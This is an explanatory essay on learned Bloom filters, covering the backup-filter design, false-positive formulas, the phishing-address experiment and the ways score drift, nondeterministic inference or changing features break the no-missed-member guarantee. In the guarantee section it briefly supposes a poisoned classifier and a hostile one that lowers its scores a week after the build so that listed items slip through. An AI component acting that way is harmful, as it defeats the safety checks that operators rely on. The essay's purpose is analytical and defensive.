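# Learned Bloom filters and their backup design as a safety layer around AI components

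## Membership queries, Bloom filters and the two kinds of error

A learned Bloom filter tests whether an item is on a stored list by combining a trained classifier with a small ordinary Bloom filter, which involves no learning. The classifier recognises many of the listed items and the ordinary filter holds the rest, so the pair never misses an item on the list. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017) proposed the design as a way to save memory in databases. It is relevant to AI safety because it places a learned component, whose mistakes nobody can rule out, inside a simple structure with provable properties. How far this carries over from lists to the behaviour of AI systems is a separate question, and largely a matter of inference.

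A membership query asks whether an item x belongs to a list K. The items on K, called members or keys, might be the records in a file, the passwords that a website forbids, or the addresses of known phishing pages. A structure that answers such queries can make two kinds of error: a false positive, which is a yes for an item that is not on the list, and a false negative, or missed member, which is a no for an item that is.

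Databases illustrate why a designer might accept false positives but not false negatives. Cassandra, a widely used database, spreads its data over many files on disk and keeps a Bloom filter for each file in memory. It queries the filter before opening a file. Apache Cassandra's *Bloom Filters* explains that the filter reports either that the data definitely does not exist in that file or that it probably does. After a false positive, the database wastes a disk read scanning the file, but its result is still correct. Operators typically accept false positives for 1% to 10% of absent items. A false negative would be far worse, because the database would skip the file that holds the record and report that no such record exists. Apache Parquet's *Bloom Filter*, the documentation of a common file format for large tables, describes the same two answers, "definitely no" or "probably yes". The database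 system DuckDB (2025) uses Parquet's filters to skip any block of rows in which the filter guarantees that there is no match, with a default false positive rate of 1%.

Records do sometimes go missing this way. Yugabyte's *Potential for missing or spurious rows with multikey lookups* describes a software fault in the company's database. When a query looked up a batch of keys and one was longer than 64 bytes, the database moved its buffer to a new place in memory but kept a pointer to the old one. The filter's mathematics was sound, but the code around it read stale memory, so the filter checks went wrong for the rest of the scan and the results could lack rows that were in the table.

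Which error does less harm depends on what the list is for. The survey *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004) describes a filter that holds unsuitable passwords and serves as a blocklist, meaning that its members are refused. A false positive makes this filter too strict and forces a user to give up an acceptable password, which is a minor nuisance. Early Unix spell-checkers used a filter that held a dictionary of correct words as an allowlist, meaning that its members were let through. A false positive made that filter too lax and let a misspelling stand.

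### A filter of twelve bits

Burton Bloom introduced the Bloom filter in 1970 for a hyphenation program. Simple rules could hyphenate most words, but around a tenth needed a table lookup, and the filter kept a compact record of which ones. A Bloom filter consists of an array of m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions. Each hash function maps an item to a position from 1 to m, scattering different items as if at random but always giving the same position for the same item. To insert an item, the filter computes the item's k positions and sets the bit at each to 1. To answer a query, it computes the queried item's k positions and returns yes if they all hold a 1, and no otherwise.

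Take an array of 12 bits, three hash functions and a list of three forbidden passwords, with positions invented for the illustration.

| Step | Positions | Array afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Empty filter | none | 0000 0000 0000 |
| Insert "dragon" | 2, 5, 11 | 0100 1000 0010 |
| Insert "monkey" | 4, 5, 9 | 0101 1000 1010 |
| Insert "qwerty" | 1, 9, 11 | 1101 1000 1010 |

Position 5 already held a 1 when "monkey" was inserted, so writing another 1 there changed nothing. Suppose a user proposes "teapot", whose positions are 3, 5 and 9. Position 3 holds a 0, so the filter answers no. That answer is certain to be correct, because inserting "teapot" would have set position 3 to 1. Another user proposes "walnut", whose positions are 1, 2 and 4. All three hold a 1, set by "qwerty", "dragon" and "monkey" respectively, so the filter answers yes although "walnut" was never on the list. This is a false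 positive, and nothing in the array distinguishes it from the correct yes for "dragon".

The filter cannot wrongly answer no for "dragon". Inserting "dragon" wrote a 1 at positions 2, 5 and 11, and no operation of the filter writes a 0, so a later query for "dragon" must find 1s at the same three positions. This holds regardless of the quality of the hash functions. A hash function that sent every item to position 1 would make the filter answer yes to everything, so every non-member would be a false positive, but the filter would still miss no member. Gopinathan and Sergey (2020), in *Certifying Certainty and Uncertainty in Approximate Membership Query Structures*, checked the argument with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Their theorem states that after an item x is inserted, followed by any series of other insertions, a query for x returns yes with probability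 1, whatever positions the hash functions produce.

The argument fails once someone clears bits. Erasing "monkey" by writing a 0 at positions 4, 5 and 9 would also clear one bit set for "dragon" and one set for "qwerty", and the filter would then answer no to both. A counting Bloom filter allows deletion by keeping a small counter at each position instead of a bit. Broder and Mitzenmacher report that four bits per counter suffice for most applications. They add that if a counter overflows and the software leaves it at its maximum, it can later fall to 0 too early and cause the filter to miss a member.

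### How often a false positive occurs

The rate follows from counting. Inserting n items with k hash functions makes kn writes to the array. A single write misses a given position with probability 1 − 1/m, so the position still holds a 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very close to e^(−kn/m) for a large array. An item that is not on the list gets a yes only if all k of its positions hold a 1. Its chance of a false positive is therefore about

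p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

More hash functions give an unlisted item more chances to hit a 0, but they also fill the array with 1s faster. Broder and Mitzenmacher show that the best compromise is k = ln 2 · (m/n), about 0.69 times the number of bits per item, and that half of the array then holds 1s. (The toy filter, with six of its twelve bits at 1, is close to this point.) With this k, p equals (1/2)^k, so a Bloom filter needs about 1.44 · log2(1/p) bits per item, which is the rule engineers use to choose its size.

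*The Case for Learned Index Structures* gives a realistic example, a list of 1.7 million phishing addresses from Google's transparency report. For a false positive rate of 1%, a Bloom filter needs 1.44 × log2(100), or about 9.6 bits per address, which comes to 2.04 MB for the whole list, and it uses seven hash functions. The filter's size does not depend on the length of the addresses, so an address of 50 characters, which takes 400 bits as plain text, still takes fewer than ten in the filter. Each tenfold cut in the false positive rate adds about 4.8 bits per address, so a rate of 0.1% would take 3.06 MB.

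No structure could do much better than a Bloom filter on an arbitrary list. Broder and Mitzenmacher consider any scheme that never misses a member and gives a false yes to at most a fraction p of all other items. Each setting of the scheme's bits produces a yes for a limited group of items, so it can represent only lists that lie wholly within that group. The scheme needs enough settings to cover every possible list, which requires at least n · log2(1/p) bits when the list size n is small compared with the universe of items. The Bloom filter uses 44% more than that minimum. The minimum applies to schemes that must handle any list, including one with no pattern. Mitzenmacher (2019) points out in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* that a learned filter may be able to use fewer bits when members resemble one another, because a classifier can exploit the resemblance.

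The formula for p is slightly wrong because it treats the k lookups as independent, an error that went uncorrected in the literature for more than thirty years. Finding a 1 at the first position is slight evidence that the array is fuller than average, which makes a 1 at the next position more likely. In *On the False-Positive Rate of Bloom Filters*, Bose, Guo and colleagues (2004) proved that with two or more hash functions the true rate is always higher than the rate given by Bloom's own version of the formula, which has (1 − 1/m)^(kn) in place of the exponential. In their smallest example, one item in a two-bit array with two hash functions, the true rate is 5/8 and Bloom's version gives 9/16. For a 12-bit array with three items and three hash functions, the exponential formula gives 14.7%, while the exact average over all possible hash outcomes is 17.1%. The gap is negligible in arrays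 of millions of bits, but Bose and colleagues suggest that it may explain why two earlier engineers measured rates slightly above the prediction in their databases and blamed their random number generators.

More importantly, the rate holds only if the queries are chosen independently of the hash functions. Mitzenmacher stresses that it then does not matter which items they are. Even an item that looks very much like a member, such as "dragon1", is no more likely to get a false yes than "teapot", because the hash functions scatter both in the same way. An engineer can therefore measure the rate on any convenient set of unlisted items and expect the same rate on other items later. This rate is over distinct items. The filter gives a repeated query the same answer each time, so one popular false positive can raise the share of wrong answers in actual traffic. Someone who knows the hash functions,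 or can read the array, can also search for items that get a false yes, and the formula does not hold for those queries.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier can also answer this yes-or-no question. It learns from labelled examples to distinguish two classes, here members and non-members. For each item x, it produces a score f(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x is a member. It answers yes whenever f(x) is at least a chosen threshold τ. Google's introductory lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam detector that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both emails go to the spam folder, and with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does.

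For a given classifier, moving the threshold τ trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose that four members score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and that four unlisted items score 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. With τ at 0.75, there are no false positives, but the classifier misses two members. Lowering τ to 0.5 recovers one of them but adds one false positive. To catch every member, τ must drop to 0.3, the lowest member score, which produces two false positives. The trade-off arises because the two groups' scores overlap. A better classifier would reduce the overlap and with it both kinds of error.

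On real data the overlap can be large. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* describes a small neural network trained to tell 1.7 million phishing addresses from harmless ones by reading them character by character. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless addresses, the network missed 55% of the phishing addresses, which would make it useless as a blocklist on its own. A stricter target, a false positive rate of 0.1% for the classifier and its backup together, raised the share of missed phishing addresses to 76%.

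A classifier's false positives also differ from those of a Bloom filter. The classifier sorts items by their resemblance to members, which hashing ignores, so its false positives fall on non-members that look like members. Its false positive rate therefore depends on which queries arrive, and an engineer who measures it on one stream learns little about the rate on a very different stream.

A learned Bloom filter keeps its classifier's threshold at a useful level and stores the members that score below it in a conventional Bloom filter, the backup filter. Carter et al. (1978), in *Exact and Approximate Membership Testers*, define an exact tester as one that determines for every item whether it is on the list. An approximate tester must accept every listed item but may also accept a small fraction of the others. By that definition the backup filter is approximate. Unlike the classifier, it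 never misses an item stored in it, but it does give false positives. If its false positive rate is 1%, it accepts about one in a hundred of the unlisted items that the classifier correctly scores below the threshold. A plain table would make neither kind of error, but it would have to store every item in full.

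## How a learned Bloom filter is built and queried

The construction comes from *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, which Tim Kraska, Alex Beutel, Ed Chi, Jeffrey Dean and Neoklis Polyzotis circulated in 2017 and published at the database conference SIGMOD in 2018. They argue more broadly that a database index is already a model of its data. A B-tree, the standard index for sorted records, takes a key and predicts the record's position to within one page. A trained model can make the same prediction, and its errors are manageable because the engineer has every key and can run the model on all of them. The engineer records the largest error in each direction, and the database searches that far on either side of each prediction.

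Kraska and colleagues apply the same reasoning to membership queries. They treat a Bloom filter as a binary classifier, though one that ignores any pattern in the list, which can waste memory. If the list consists of every integer from 0 to n − 1, two comparisons are enough to determine membership exactly, using the same small amount of memory however large n is. A conventional Bloom filter with a 1% false positive rate would still use 9.6 bits for each integer. Phishing addresses are less regular than consecutive integers, but they resemble one another enough for a classifier to recognise some of them.

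### The build and the query

The builder needs the list K and a sample of non-members, ideally taken from logs of past queries. The build then runs as follows.

1. Split the non-members at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Train the classifier f on all of K, labelled 1, and on the training non-members, labelled 0.
3. Score the validation non-members, and set τ so that the share of them scoring τ or more equals the false positive rate chosen for the classifier.
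4. Score every member of K and collect those that score below τ.
5. Create a conventional Bloom filter of the right size for the collected members and insert them. This is the backup filter.
6. Measure the false positive rate on the test non-members.

Training in step 2 minimises the log loss

L = −Σ [y · log f(x) + (1 − y) · log(1 − f(x))],

where y is the item's label and the sum runs over all training examples. A member that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a member that scores 0.1 adds 2.3, so training works hardest on confident mistakes.

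The builder sets the threshold using non-members that were not in the training data. A classifier can memorise the non-members it was trained on and score them lower than new ones, so a threshold set on them would let through more false positives than expected. Members do not need to be held out, because K is the complete list and the builder can count exactly how many the classifier misses. A classifier that has memorised some members saves as much space as one that has found a real pattern, provided that it is no larger.

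A query for an item x takes at most three steps.

1. Compute the score f(x).
2. If f(x) is at least τ, answer yes.
3. Otherwise, look x up in the backup filter and return that filter's answer.

The eight items from the earlier threshold example cover every possible outcome. With τ at 0.5, the backup filter holds one member instead of four.

| Items | Scores | Classifier | Backup filter | Final answer |
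|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | yes | not consulted | yes, correct |
| One member | 0.30 | no | yes | yes, correct |
| One unlisted item | 0.70 | yes | not consulted | yes, a false positive |
| Three unlisted items | 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | no | usually no | usually no, correct |

Every member gets a yes from either the classifier or the backup filter. The backup filter can only change the classifier's no to a yes, so even a larger one could not correct the classifier's mistaken yes for the unlisted item that scored 0.70. Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Filter* that the false positive rate of the whole structure can therefore never be lower than the classifier's own rate.

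Mitzenmacher notes that the classifier can be any method that estimates the probability of membership, not just a neural network. It can also use information that the backup filter does not. For phishing addresses, Kraska and colleagues suggest using domain registration records and data about the server's IP address, which could improve the classifier and so shrink the backup filter.

Adding a member later requires no retraining. The operator scores the new item and, if the score is below τ, inserts it into the backup filter. Mitzenmacher warns that such an insertion raises the false positive rate more than it would in a conventional filter for the whole list, because the backup filter is smaller.

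### The combined false positive rate

Let FPR_f be the classifier's false positive rate and FPR_B the backup filter's. An unlisted item scores τ or more with probability FPR_f and gets a false yes at once. With probability 1 − FPR_f it goes on to the backup filter, which gives a false yes with probability FPR_B. The hash functions take no account of scores, so FPR_B is the same for every unlisted item that gets this far. The overall rate is therefore

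FPR = FPR_f + (1 − FPR_f) · FPR_B.

Kraska and colleagues set both FPR_f and FPR_B to p/2, which gives an overall rate of p − p²/4, just under the target p. Suppose p is 1% and 100,000 queries arrive for unlisted items. The classifier wrongly accepts 500 of them. The backup filter receives the other 99,500 and wrongly accepts 0.5% of those, or about 498, for a total of about 998 and a rate of 0.998%.

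The equal split is only for convenience, and any classifier rate below p will work. Solving the formula for FPR_B gives the backup filter's required rate, (p − FPR_f)/(1 − FPR_f). When p is 1%, a classifier rate of 0.2% leaves about 0.8% for the backup filter, and a classifier rate of 0.8% leaves about 0.2%. A stricter classifier misses more members, so the backup filter must hold more items but needs fewer bits for each. A more lenient classifier has the opposite effect.

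The best way to split the permitted false positives between the classifier and the backup filter depends on the data and the target rate. Fumagalli, Raimondi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Choice of General Purpose Classifiers in Learned Bloom Filters*, trained five kinds of classifier on about 44,000 malicious and 310,000 harmless web addresses and varied the classifier's share. At a target of 0.1%, the structure was smallest when the classifier's share was low and grew as that share rose. At 1% and 2%, most of the classifiers did best with an intermediate share. A builder can find the best split by trying a range of thresholds, since each threshold determines how many members the classifier misses and therefore how large the backup filter must be.

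### The phishing experiment

Kraska and colleagues tested the design on the list of 1.7 million phishing addresses. The non-members were a mix of random valid addresses and harmless ones that someone could mistake for phishing addresses. The small neural network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU). It represents each character as 32 numbers and keeps a running summary of the address in 16 numbers, from which it computes the score.

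The network takes up 0.0259 MB. That figure fits an alphabet of 128 characters and four bytes per weight. The network would then have 4,096 weights for the characters, 2,352 for the recurrent unit and 17 for the final score, which total 6,465 weights, or 25,860 bytes.

For an overall false positive rate of 1%, the classifier was allowed 0.5%. The threshold chosen on the validation set gave 0.4976% on the test set, so it carried over well to new addresses from the same mixture. The classifier missed 55% of the phishing addresses, about 935,000, and these went into the backup filter. A Bloom filter with a false positive rate of 0.5% needs 1.44 × log2(200), or about 11 bits per item, which comes to 1.29 MB. Adding the classifier brings the total to 1.31 MB, compared with 2.04 MB for a conventional filter. The table repeats the calculation for a target of 0.1%. The totals and savings are published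 figures, and the arithmetic reproduces both totals to within 0.01 MB.

| | Target 1% | Target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for the classifier and for the backup, each | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Members that the classifier misses | 55% | 76% |
| Addresses in the backup filter | 935,000 | 1,292,000 |
| Bits per address in the backup filter | 11.0 | 15.8 |
| Size of the backup filter | 1.29 MB | 2.56 MB |
| Total with the classifier | 1.31 MB | 2.59 MB |
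| Conventional Bloom filter | 2.04 MB | 3.06 MB |
| Saving | 36% | 15% |

The learned filter stores fewer addresses than the conventional one but uses more bits for each, because the classifier uses up half of the permitted false positives. Halving a Bloom filter's false positive rate takes almost 1.5 extra bits per stored item, according to *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (Mitzenmacher, 2018). These extra bits reduce the saving at both targets, but they do not explain why it falls from 36% to 15%. Their number is the same at both targets, so they are a smaller proportion of the 14.4 bits per address that a conventional filter needs at 0.1% than of the 9.6 bits it needs at 1%.

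The saving falls because the classifier misses more members at the stricter target. To flag only one harmless address in 2,000 instead of one in 200, the threshold must rise above the scores of another 21% of the phishing addresses. If the classifier had still missed only 55%, the total at the stricter target would have been about 1.87 MB, a saving of 39%. A conventional filter can always cut its false-positive rate tenfold by using 4.8 more bits per item, whereas the number of additional members a stricter classifier misses depends on how far the scores of members and non-members overlap. By the same arithmetic, the learned filter would save nothing if the classifier missed about 86% of members at the 1% target, or about 90% at the 0.1% target.

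The memory saving depends as much on the choice of non-members as on the target false positive rate. When Kraska and colleagues validated and tested the filter on random addresses only, the saving at a 1% false positive rate rose to 60%. When they used only harmless addresses that resemble phishing pages, it fell to 21%. These savings imply that the classifier missed roughly a third of the phishing addresses in the first, easier test and two thirds in the second.

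An earlier draft of the paper reported larger savings, 47% at the 1% target and 28% at 0.1%. Its sizes for the 1% target match a design that allows the classifier and the backup filter a 1% false positive rate each. Such a structure has an overall rate of 1.99% under the combined formula, so the draft compared it with a conventional filter that made about half as many errors. A conventional filter at 1.99% needs only 1.73 MB, which reduces the draft's saving from 47% to about 38%. Kraska and colleagues credit Mitzenmacher with identifying the formula when he reviewed their paper.

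Kraska and colleagues also tried using the score as a hash function. This arrangement divides the range from 0 to 1 into a million equal intervals, with one bit for each, and sets a bit to 1 if any member's score falls in that interval. A separate Bloom filter holds all 1.7 million addresses, and the structure answers yes only if the bit is 1 and the Bloom filter also reports a match. A non-member must pass both tests to be accepted, so the two false positive rates multiply. The published sizes imply that the score test alone lets through about a tenth of non-members, so the Bloom filter's own rate can be ten times the target. This arrangement saved 41% of the memory at the 1% target and 27% at 0.1%, more than the version with a backup filter. They caution that the result depends on how one divides the range of scores, and that the usual measures of a classifier's accuracy do not predict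 it well.

### When the classifier pays for its own size

In the phishing experiment the classifier takes up only 2% of the total size, but a larger network or a shorter list would raise that share. Mitzenmacher derives a condition for when a learned filter beats a conventional one of the same total size. Let n be the number of members, q the share of members that the classifier misses, ζ the classifier's size in bits, and b the backup filter's size in bits divided by n. The backup filter holds only qn items, so it has b/q bits per item. In a well-tuned Bloom filter, each additional bit per item multiplies the false positive rate by α ≈ 0.6185, so the backup filter's rate is α^(b/q).

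A conventional filter with the same total memory has b + ζ/n bits per item and a false positive rate of α^(b + ζ/n). The learned filter does at least as well if

FPR_f + (1 − FPR_f) · α^(b/q) ≤ α^(b + ζ/n).

Taking logarithms to the base α, which reverses the inequality because α is less than 1, gives a limit on the classifier's size:

ζ/n ≤ log_α(FPR_f + (1 − FPR_f) · α^(b/q)) − b.

The logarithm on the right is the number of bits per item a conventional filter would need to match the learned filter's false positive rate. Subtracting b, the bits the backup filter uses, gives the maximum number of bits per item the classifier can use.

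In Mitzenmacher's example, the classifier has a false positive rate of 1% and misses half the members, and the total budget is 8 bits per member. A conventional filter of that size has a false positive rate of 0.6185^8, or 0.0214. If the classifier takes 3 of the 8 bits, 5 bits per member remain for the backup filter. Because the backup filter holds only the half that the classifier misses, it has 10 bits for each member it holds, and its false positive rate is 0.6185^10, or 0.0082. The overall rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0082 = 0.0181, about 15% lower than the conventional filter's rate with the same memory. With 5 bits per member for the backup filter, the classifier can take up to about 3.35 bits per member before a conventional filter of the same total size does better.

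The phishing classifier is far smaller than the condition requires. Its 0.0259 MB, spread over 1.7 million addresses, comes to 0.12 bits per address, and the condition allows about 3.5 bits at the 1% target. The network could be almost thirty times larger, without catching any more addresses, before the learned filter stopped saving space. But this margin depends on the length of the list. If the same network missed the same 55% on a shorter list, it would stop saving space at about 59,000 addresses. For a list of 17,000, the network alone would take 12 bits per address, more than an entire conventional filter. Mitzenmacher therefore considers it important to ask how fast a classifier must grow to keep up with a growing list. Learned filters may prove very effective if the classifier grows more slowly than the list.

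On lists of moderate length, a more accurate classifier can make a worse filter. In *A Critical Analysis of Classifier Selection in Learned Bloom Filters*, Malchiodi, Raimondi and colleagues (2022) compared classifiers on a set of web addresses in which about 80,000 malicious ones were the members. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, took 259 kilobits, or 3.2 bits per member. A linear classifier took 5.9 kilobits, or under 0.1 bits per member. The larger models separated members from non-members only slightly better, and in most cases the filter with the linear classifier had fewer false positives for the same total memory. Malchiodi and colleagues had already dropped recurrent networks, the type used in the phishing experiment, because preliminary tests showed they were too inaccurate for their size.

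Sabale and colleagues tested the trade-off by fixing the total memory and giving the classifier a growing share. They used two later variants of the learned filter and four datasets of malicious web addresses, malware, a web blocklist and network traffic. On all four, the false positive rate eventually rose as the backup filters lost memory to the classifier, reaching well above 10% when the classifier took most of the space. Sato and Matsui (2025) report in *Cascaded Learned Bloom Filter for Optimizing Model-Filter Size Balance and Fast Rejection* that builders seldom look for the best division. Most construction methods take the trained classifier as given and adjust only the thresholds and the filters around it. Sato and Matsui instead train a large model made of many small ones and use an optimiser to choose how many to keep.

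## Why no listed item is missed, and what that depends on

A learned Bloom filter answers yes for every member of its list, however poor its classifier is. Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024), in *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters*, call this property completeness. In the notation used here, it reads

for every x in K, Pr[the filter answers yes for x] = 1.

The probability covers the random choices made while building the filter, such as those involved in picking hash functions and training the classifier. A value of exactly 1 means no unlucky choice can make the filter miss a member. For items outside K, the condition only caps the chance of a false positive at a chosen rate.

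For a fixed classifier f and threshold τ, the builder inserts every member that scores below τ into the backup filter. The proof then has two cases for any member x.

- If f(x) ≥ τ, the filter answers yes immediately.
- If f(x) < τ, the builder inserted x into the backup filter. A conventional Bloom filter never misses an item that someone has inserted, so the backup filter answers yes.

Every score falls into one of the two cases, so every member gets a yes.

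The proof holds even if the classifier is inaccurate. If the classifier scores everything 0, the whole list goes into the backup filter, and the structure becomes a conventional Bloom filter with an unnecessary extra step. If it scores everything 1, every query returns yes, which is useless but misses no member. An adversarial classifier, perhaps one trained on poisoned data, might score every member 0 and everything else 1. This wastes memory and makes every non-member a false positive, but no member is missed because the backup filter contains them all. The training data also need not include the whole list. Almashaqbeh and colleagues allow it to contain any subset of the members, as long as the builder later scores every member.

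Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020), in *Algorithms with Predictions*, place the learned Bloom filter in a wider family of algorithms that use a prediction without relying on it to be right. Their simplest example resembles the learned index described earlier. A bad prediction of an item's position makes the search longer, but the search still finds the item. In a learned Bloom filter, a bad classifier increases memory use and false positives.

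The guarantee that no listed item is missed holds only if the classifier is fixed before the builder fills the backup filter. A hostile classifier that checked the date and lowered its scores a week after the build could cause the system to miss listed items.

### The classifier must repeat its answer

The proof uses the score f(x) twice. At build time, the score determines whether x goes into the backup filter, and at query time it determines whether a lookup checks that filter. The proof assumes the two scores are equal. If they can differ, a member falls into one of four cases.

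| Score at build | Score at query | In the backup filter | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| below τ | below τ | yes | yes |
| below τ | τ or more | yes | yes |
| τ or more | τ or more | no | yes |
| τ or more | below τ | no | usually no, a missed member |

A change in a member's score causes a miss only if the score falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold τ after the build can also cause a miss, but lowering it cannot. In the earlier eight-item example, with τ at 0.5, the members scoring 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 are not in the backup filter. If an operator who wants fewer false positives raises τ to 0.75, the filter returns no for the member scoring 0.60.

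In the phishing experiment in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the classifier recognised 45% of the listed addresses, about 765,000. These addresses are not in the backup filter, so they are accepted only as long as the classifier scores them above the threshold. If a new version of the classifier scored just 1% of them below it, 7,650 known phishing addresses would depend on the backup filter, which has a false positive rate of 0.5% and would accept about 38 of them by chance. Leaving addresses out of the backup filter is also what saves memory, so a classifier that recognises more of the list saves more memory and leaves more addresses dependent on it.

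Two later variants, both described by Sabale and colleagues, are even more sensitive to changes in score because they have several score boundaries where the basic design has one. Ada-BF divides items into groups by score and uses a different number of hash functions for each group. A member whose score drifts into a group with more hash functions is looked up at positions that its insertion did not set. The partitioned learned Bloom filter also groups items by score, but gives each group its own backup filter. A member whose score drifts into a neighbouring group is then looked up in a filter that does not hold it.

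Replacing the model is the most obvious way to change a score. OpenAI offers a moderation service that scores text and images for harmful content. According to its documentation, the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies based on the scores may need recalibrating. An operator who built a learned filter on those scores would lose the guarantee at the next upgrade, even if the new model were more accurate overall. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the service, lists a dated model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which an operator could select instead of the latest one to avoid planned upgrades. However, even a fixed model can give different scores from one run to the next.

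### Non-deterministic inference

Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in their last digits. A server that runs a large language model usually processes requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is. Willison (2025) quotes a paper from the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this varying load as the main reason language model services are non-deterministic, whichever kind of chip they run on.

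In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often batching changes a model's raw scores for the next token. They ran the same prompts individually and in batches of different sizes and orders, then compared the scores bit by bit. With the default settings of vLLM, a common program for serving language models, 177 of 296 comparisons matched exactly for Llama 3.1 8B and 70 for Gemma 3 4B. With a vLLM mode designed to remove the effect of batching, all 296 matched for Llama, but 193 or 242 matched for Gemma, depending on the attention code used.

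A mismatch in the last bit rarely changes a decision. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, reran 350 requests under varying load and found that the first few hundred tokens of each answer were typically unchanged. A different token comes out only if the rounding error is large enough to reorder the leading candidates. Similarly, rounding could make a learned Bloom filter miss only those members whose scores are very close to τ. But a list of a million members may well include some of these, and the guarantee covers every member.

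A safety margin would prevent misses if no member's score ever changed by more than δ. The builder inserts every member that scores below τ + δ into the backup filter, while queries still use τ as the threshold. A member left out of the backup filter scored at least τ + δ at build time, so it scores at least τ at query time and the classifier accepts it. The margin adds some entries to the backup filter. In the extreme case, the builder stores the whole list there and no longer depends on the classifier at all.

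It is hard to find a δ that is a true bound. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that different hardware can give slightly different results even at the same numerical precision, so a margin measured on one machine may be too small on another. The operator can instead make the scores repeat exactly. Qin and colleagues built a server that does this for a fixed model and platform. Its outputs matched in all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models, and they support the claim with machine-checked proofs. However, exact repetition can slow a server down. In a test by Gond and colleagues, only one of the eleven requests in a batch needed a deterministic answer, but running the whole batch deterministically in an existing server cut its output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. For a classifier as small as the phishing network,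 the operator can avoid the problem by always scoring one address at a time with the same code on the same type of processor.

Random sampling is a greater threat than rounding. Some systems ask a language model to write its verdict and pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. For 32% of the prompts, the model's decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed at least once. With a different grading model, the share was 27.3%. The paper measured decisions about whether to answer a request, not membership scores, but the proof would not hold for a classifier that varied this much.

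Moderation systems run without deliberate randomness look much steadier. *BELLS-O* (2026) repeated its content moderation tests five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The standard deviation of each system's accuracy was at most 0.0074, or about ten prompts in a set of 1,400. This suggests that average performance is stable, but it doesn't show whether individual verdicts repeat. If ten verdicts change from wrong to right and ten others change from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same, but some of the new errors could be missed members.

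### Features that change by themselves

Even a frozen, deterministic classifier can give the same item a different score if its input changes. Kraska and colleagues suggest giving the phishing classifier domain registration (WHOIS) records and IP address data, both of which can change. They write that adding such data would keep the property of no false negatives, but that is true only if the data are the same at query time as when the filter was built.

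Suppose the classifier has learned that new domains are suspicious. At build time, a phishing page on a two-day-old domain scores 0.8, so the builder leaves it out of the backup filter. A year later, the score has dropped to 0.4, below the threshold, because the domain is older, and the filter returns no even though the model and the address are unchanged. Moving the page to another server could have the same effect, as could a registry lookup that times out and returns an empty record. Mitzenmacher defines f as a function of the queried item alone, and a score that also depends on the date or an outside database does not fit that definition.

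Saving each member's features at build time for use in later queries would take more space than a conventional filter. Even a single two-byte number takes 16 bits per address, while a conventional filter with a 1% false positive rate needs only 9.6 bits per address. The saved table would also have to be searchable by address, so it would already show which addresses are on the list. It is simpler to use only features computed from the address itself, or to put every member in the backup filter.

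### The list, the encoding and the backup filter

Like a conventional Bloom filter, a learned one also needs a finite list that is available in full when the filter is built. The builder can train the model on a sample of the list but must score every member. If the builder scored only a tenth of the members and inserted those below the threshold into the backup filter, the low-scoring members among the other nine tenths would be missing from it.

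The software must also encode items identically at build and query time. Suppose the build converts addresses to lower case and the query code does not. A link to "Example.com" leads to the same site as "example.com", but the hash functions map the two strings to unrelated positions, and a network that reads the address character by character may score them differently. The proof still holds, because the queried string was never on the list, but the filter can let a listed site through. A trailing slash or a different encoding of an accented letter can cause the same problem.

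Finally, the backup filter must keep all its 1s. In a well-tuned filter, half the bits are 1s, set by the kn writes made when the filter was built, so each 1 serves an average of 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, stored members. Changing a single 1 to a 0 typically causes one or two missed members. If a failed restart loaded an empty backup filter, the system would miss all 935,000 phishing addresses that the filter should contain. Loading an old backup filter with a new classifier is harder to notice, because both files are intact but don't match. It is safest to store and replace the classifier, threshold and backup filter as a single unit.

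### Two designs without the guarantee

The guarantee that no listed item is missed depends on what happens after the classifier answers no, so combining a classifier with a Bloom filter is not enough by itself. *Learned LSM-trees* (Fidalgo and Ye, 2025) compares two arrangements in a log-structured merge tree, which stores data on disk in several levels, each much larger than the one before. A conventional lookup checks a Bloom filter for each level and searches the level only if the filter answers yes.

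In the faster arrangement, a classifier predicts whether the key is in a given level. If it predicts no, the lookup skips that level's Bloom filter. This made lookups 1.56 to 2.28 times as fast, but if the classifier wrongly predicts no, nothing corrects the error and the lookup misses the key in that level. The other arrangement uses a learned Bloom filter for each level, with a backup filter for the keys that the classifier misses. It ran at about the same speed as the conventional design.

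| Lookups | Missed keys, classifier skips filters | Missed keys, classifier with backup |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.25% | 0% |
| Sequential | 21.25% | 0% |
| Level 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Level 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Level 2 | 3.75% | 0% |
| Level 3 | 31.25% | 0% |

All the non-zero rates are multiples of 1/80, so the samples may have been small and the exact percentages deserve little weight. The zeros in the last column do not depend on sample size, since they follow from the proof if the code is correct. The filter-skipping design can miss listed items because it checks nothing after a negative prediction. Fidalgo and Ye nevertheless list it as having guaranteed correctness, because it checks the original Bloom filter after a positive prediction.

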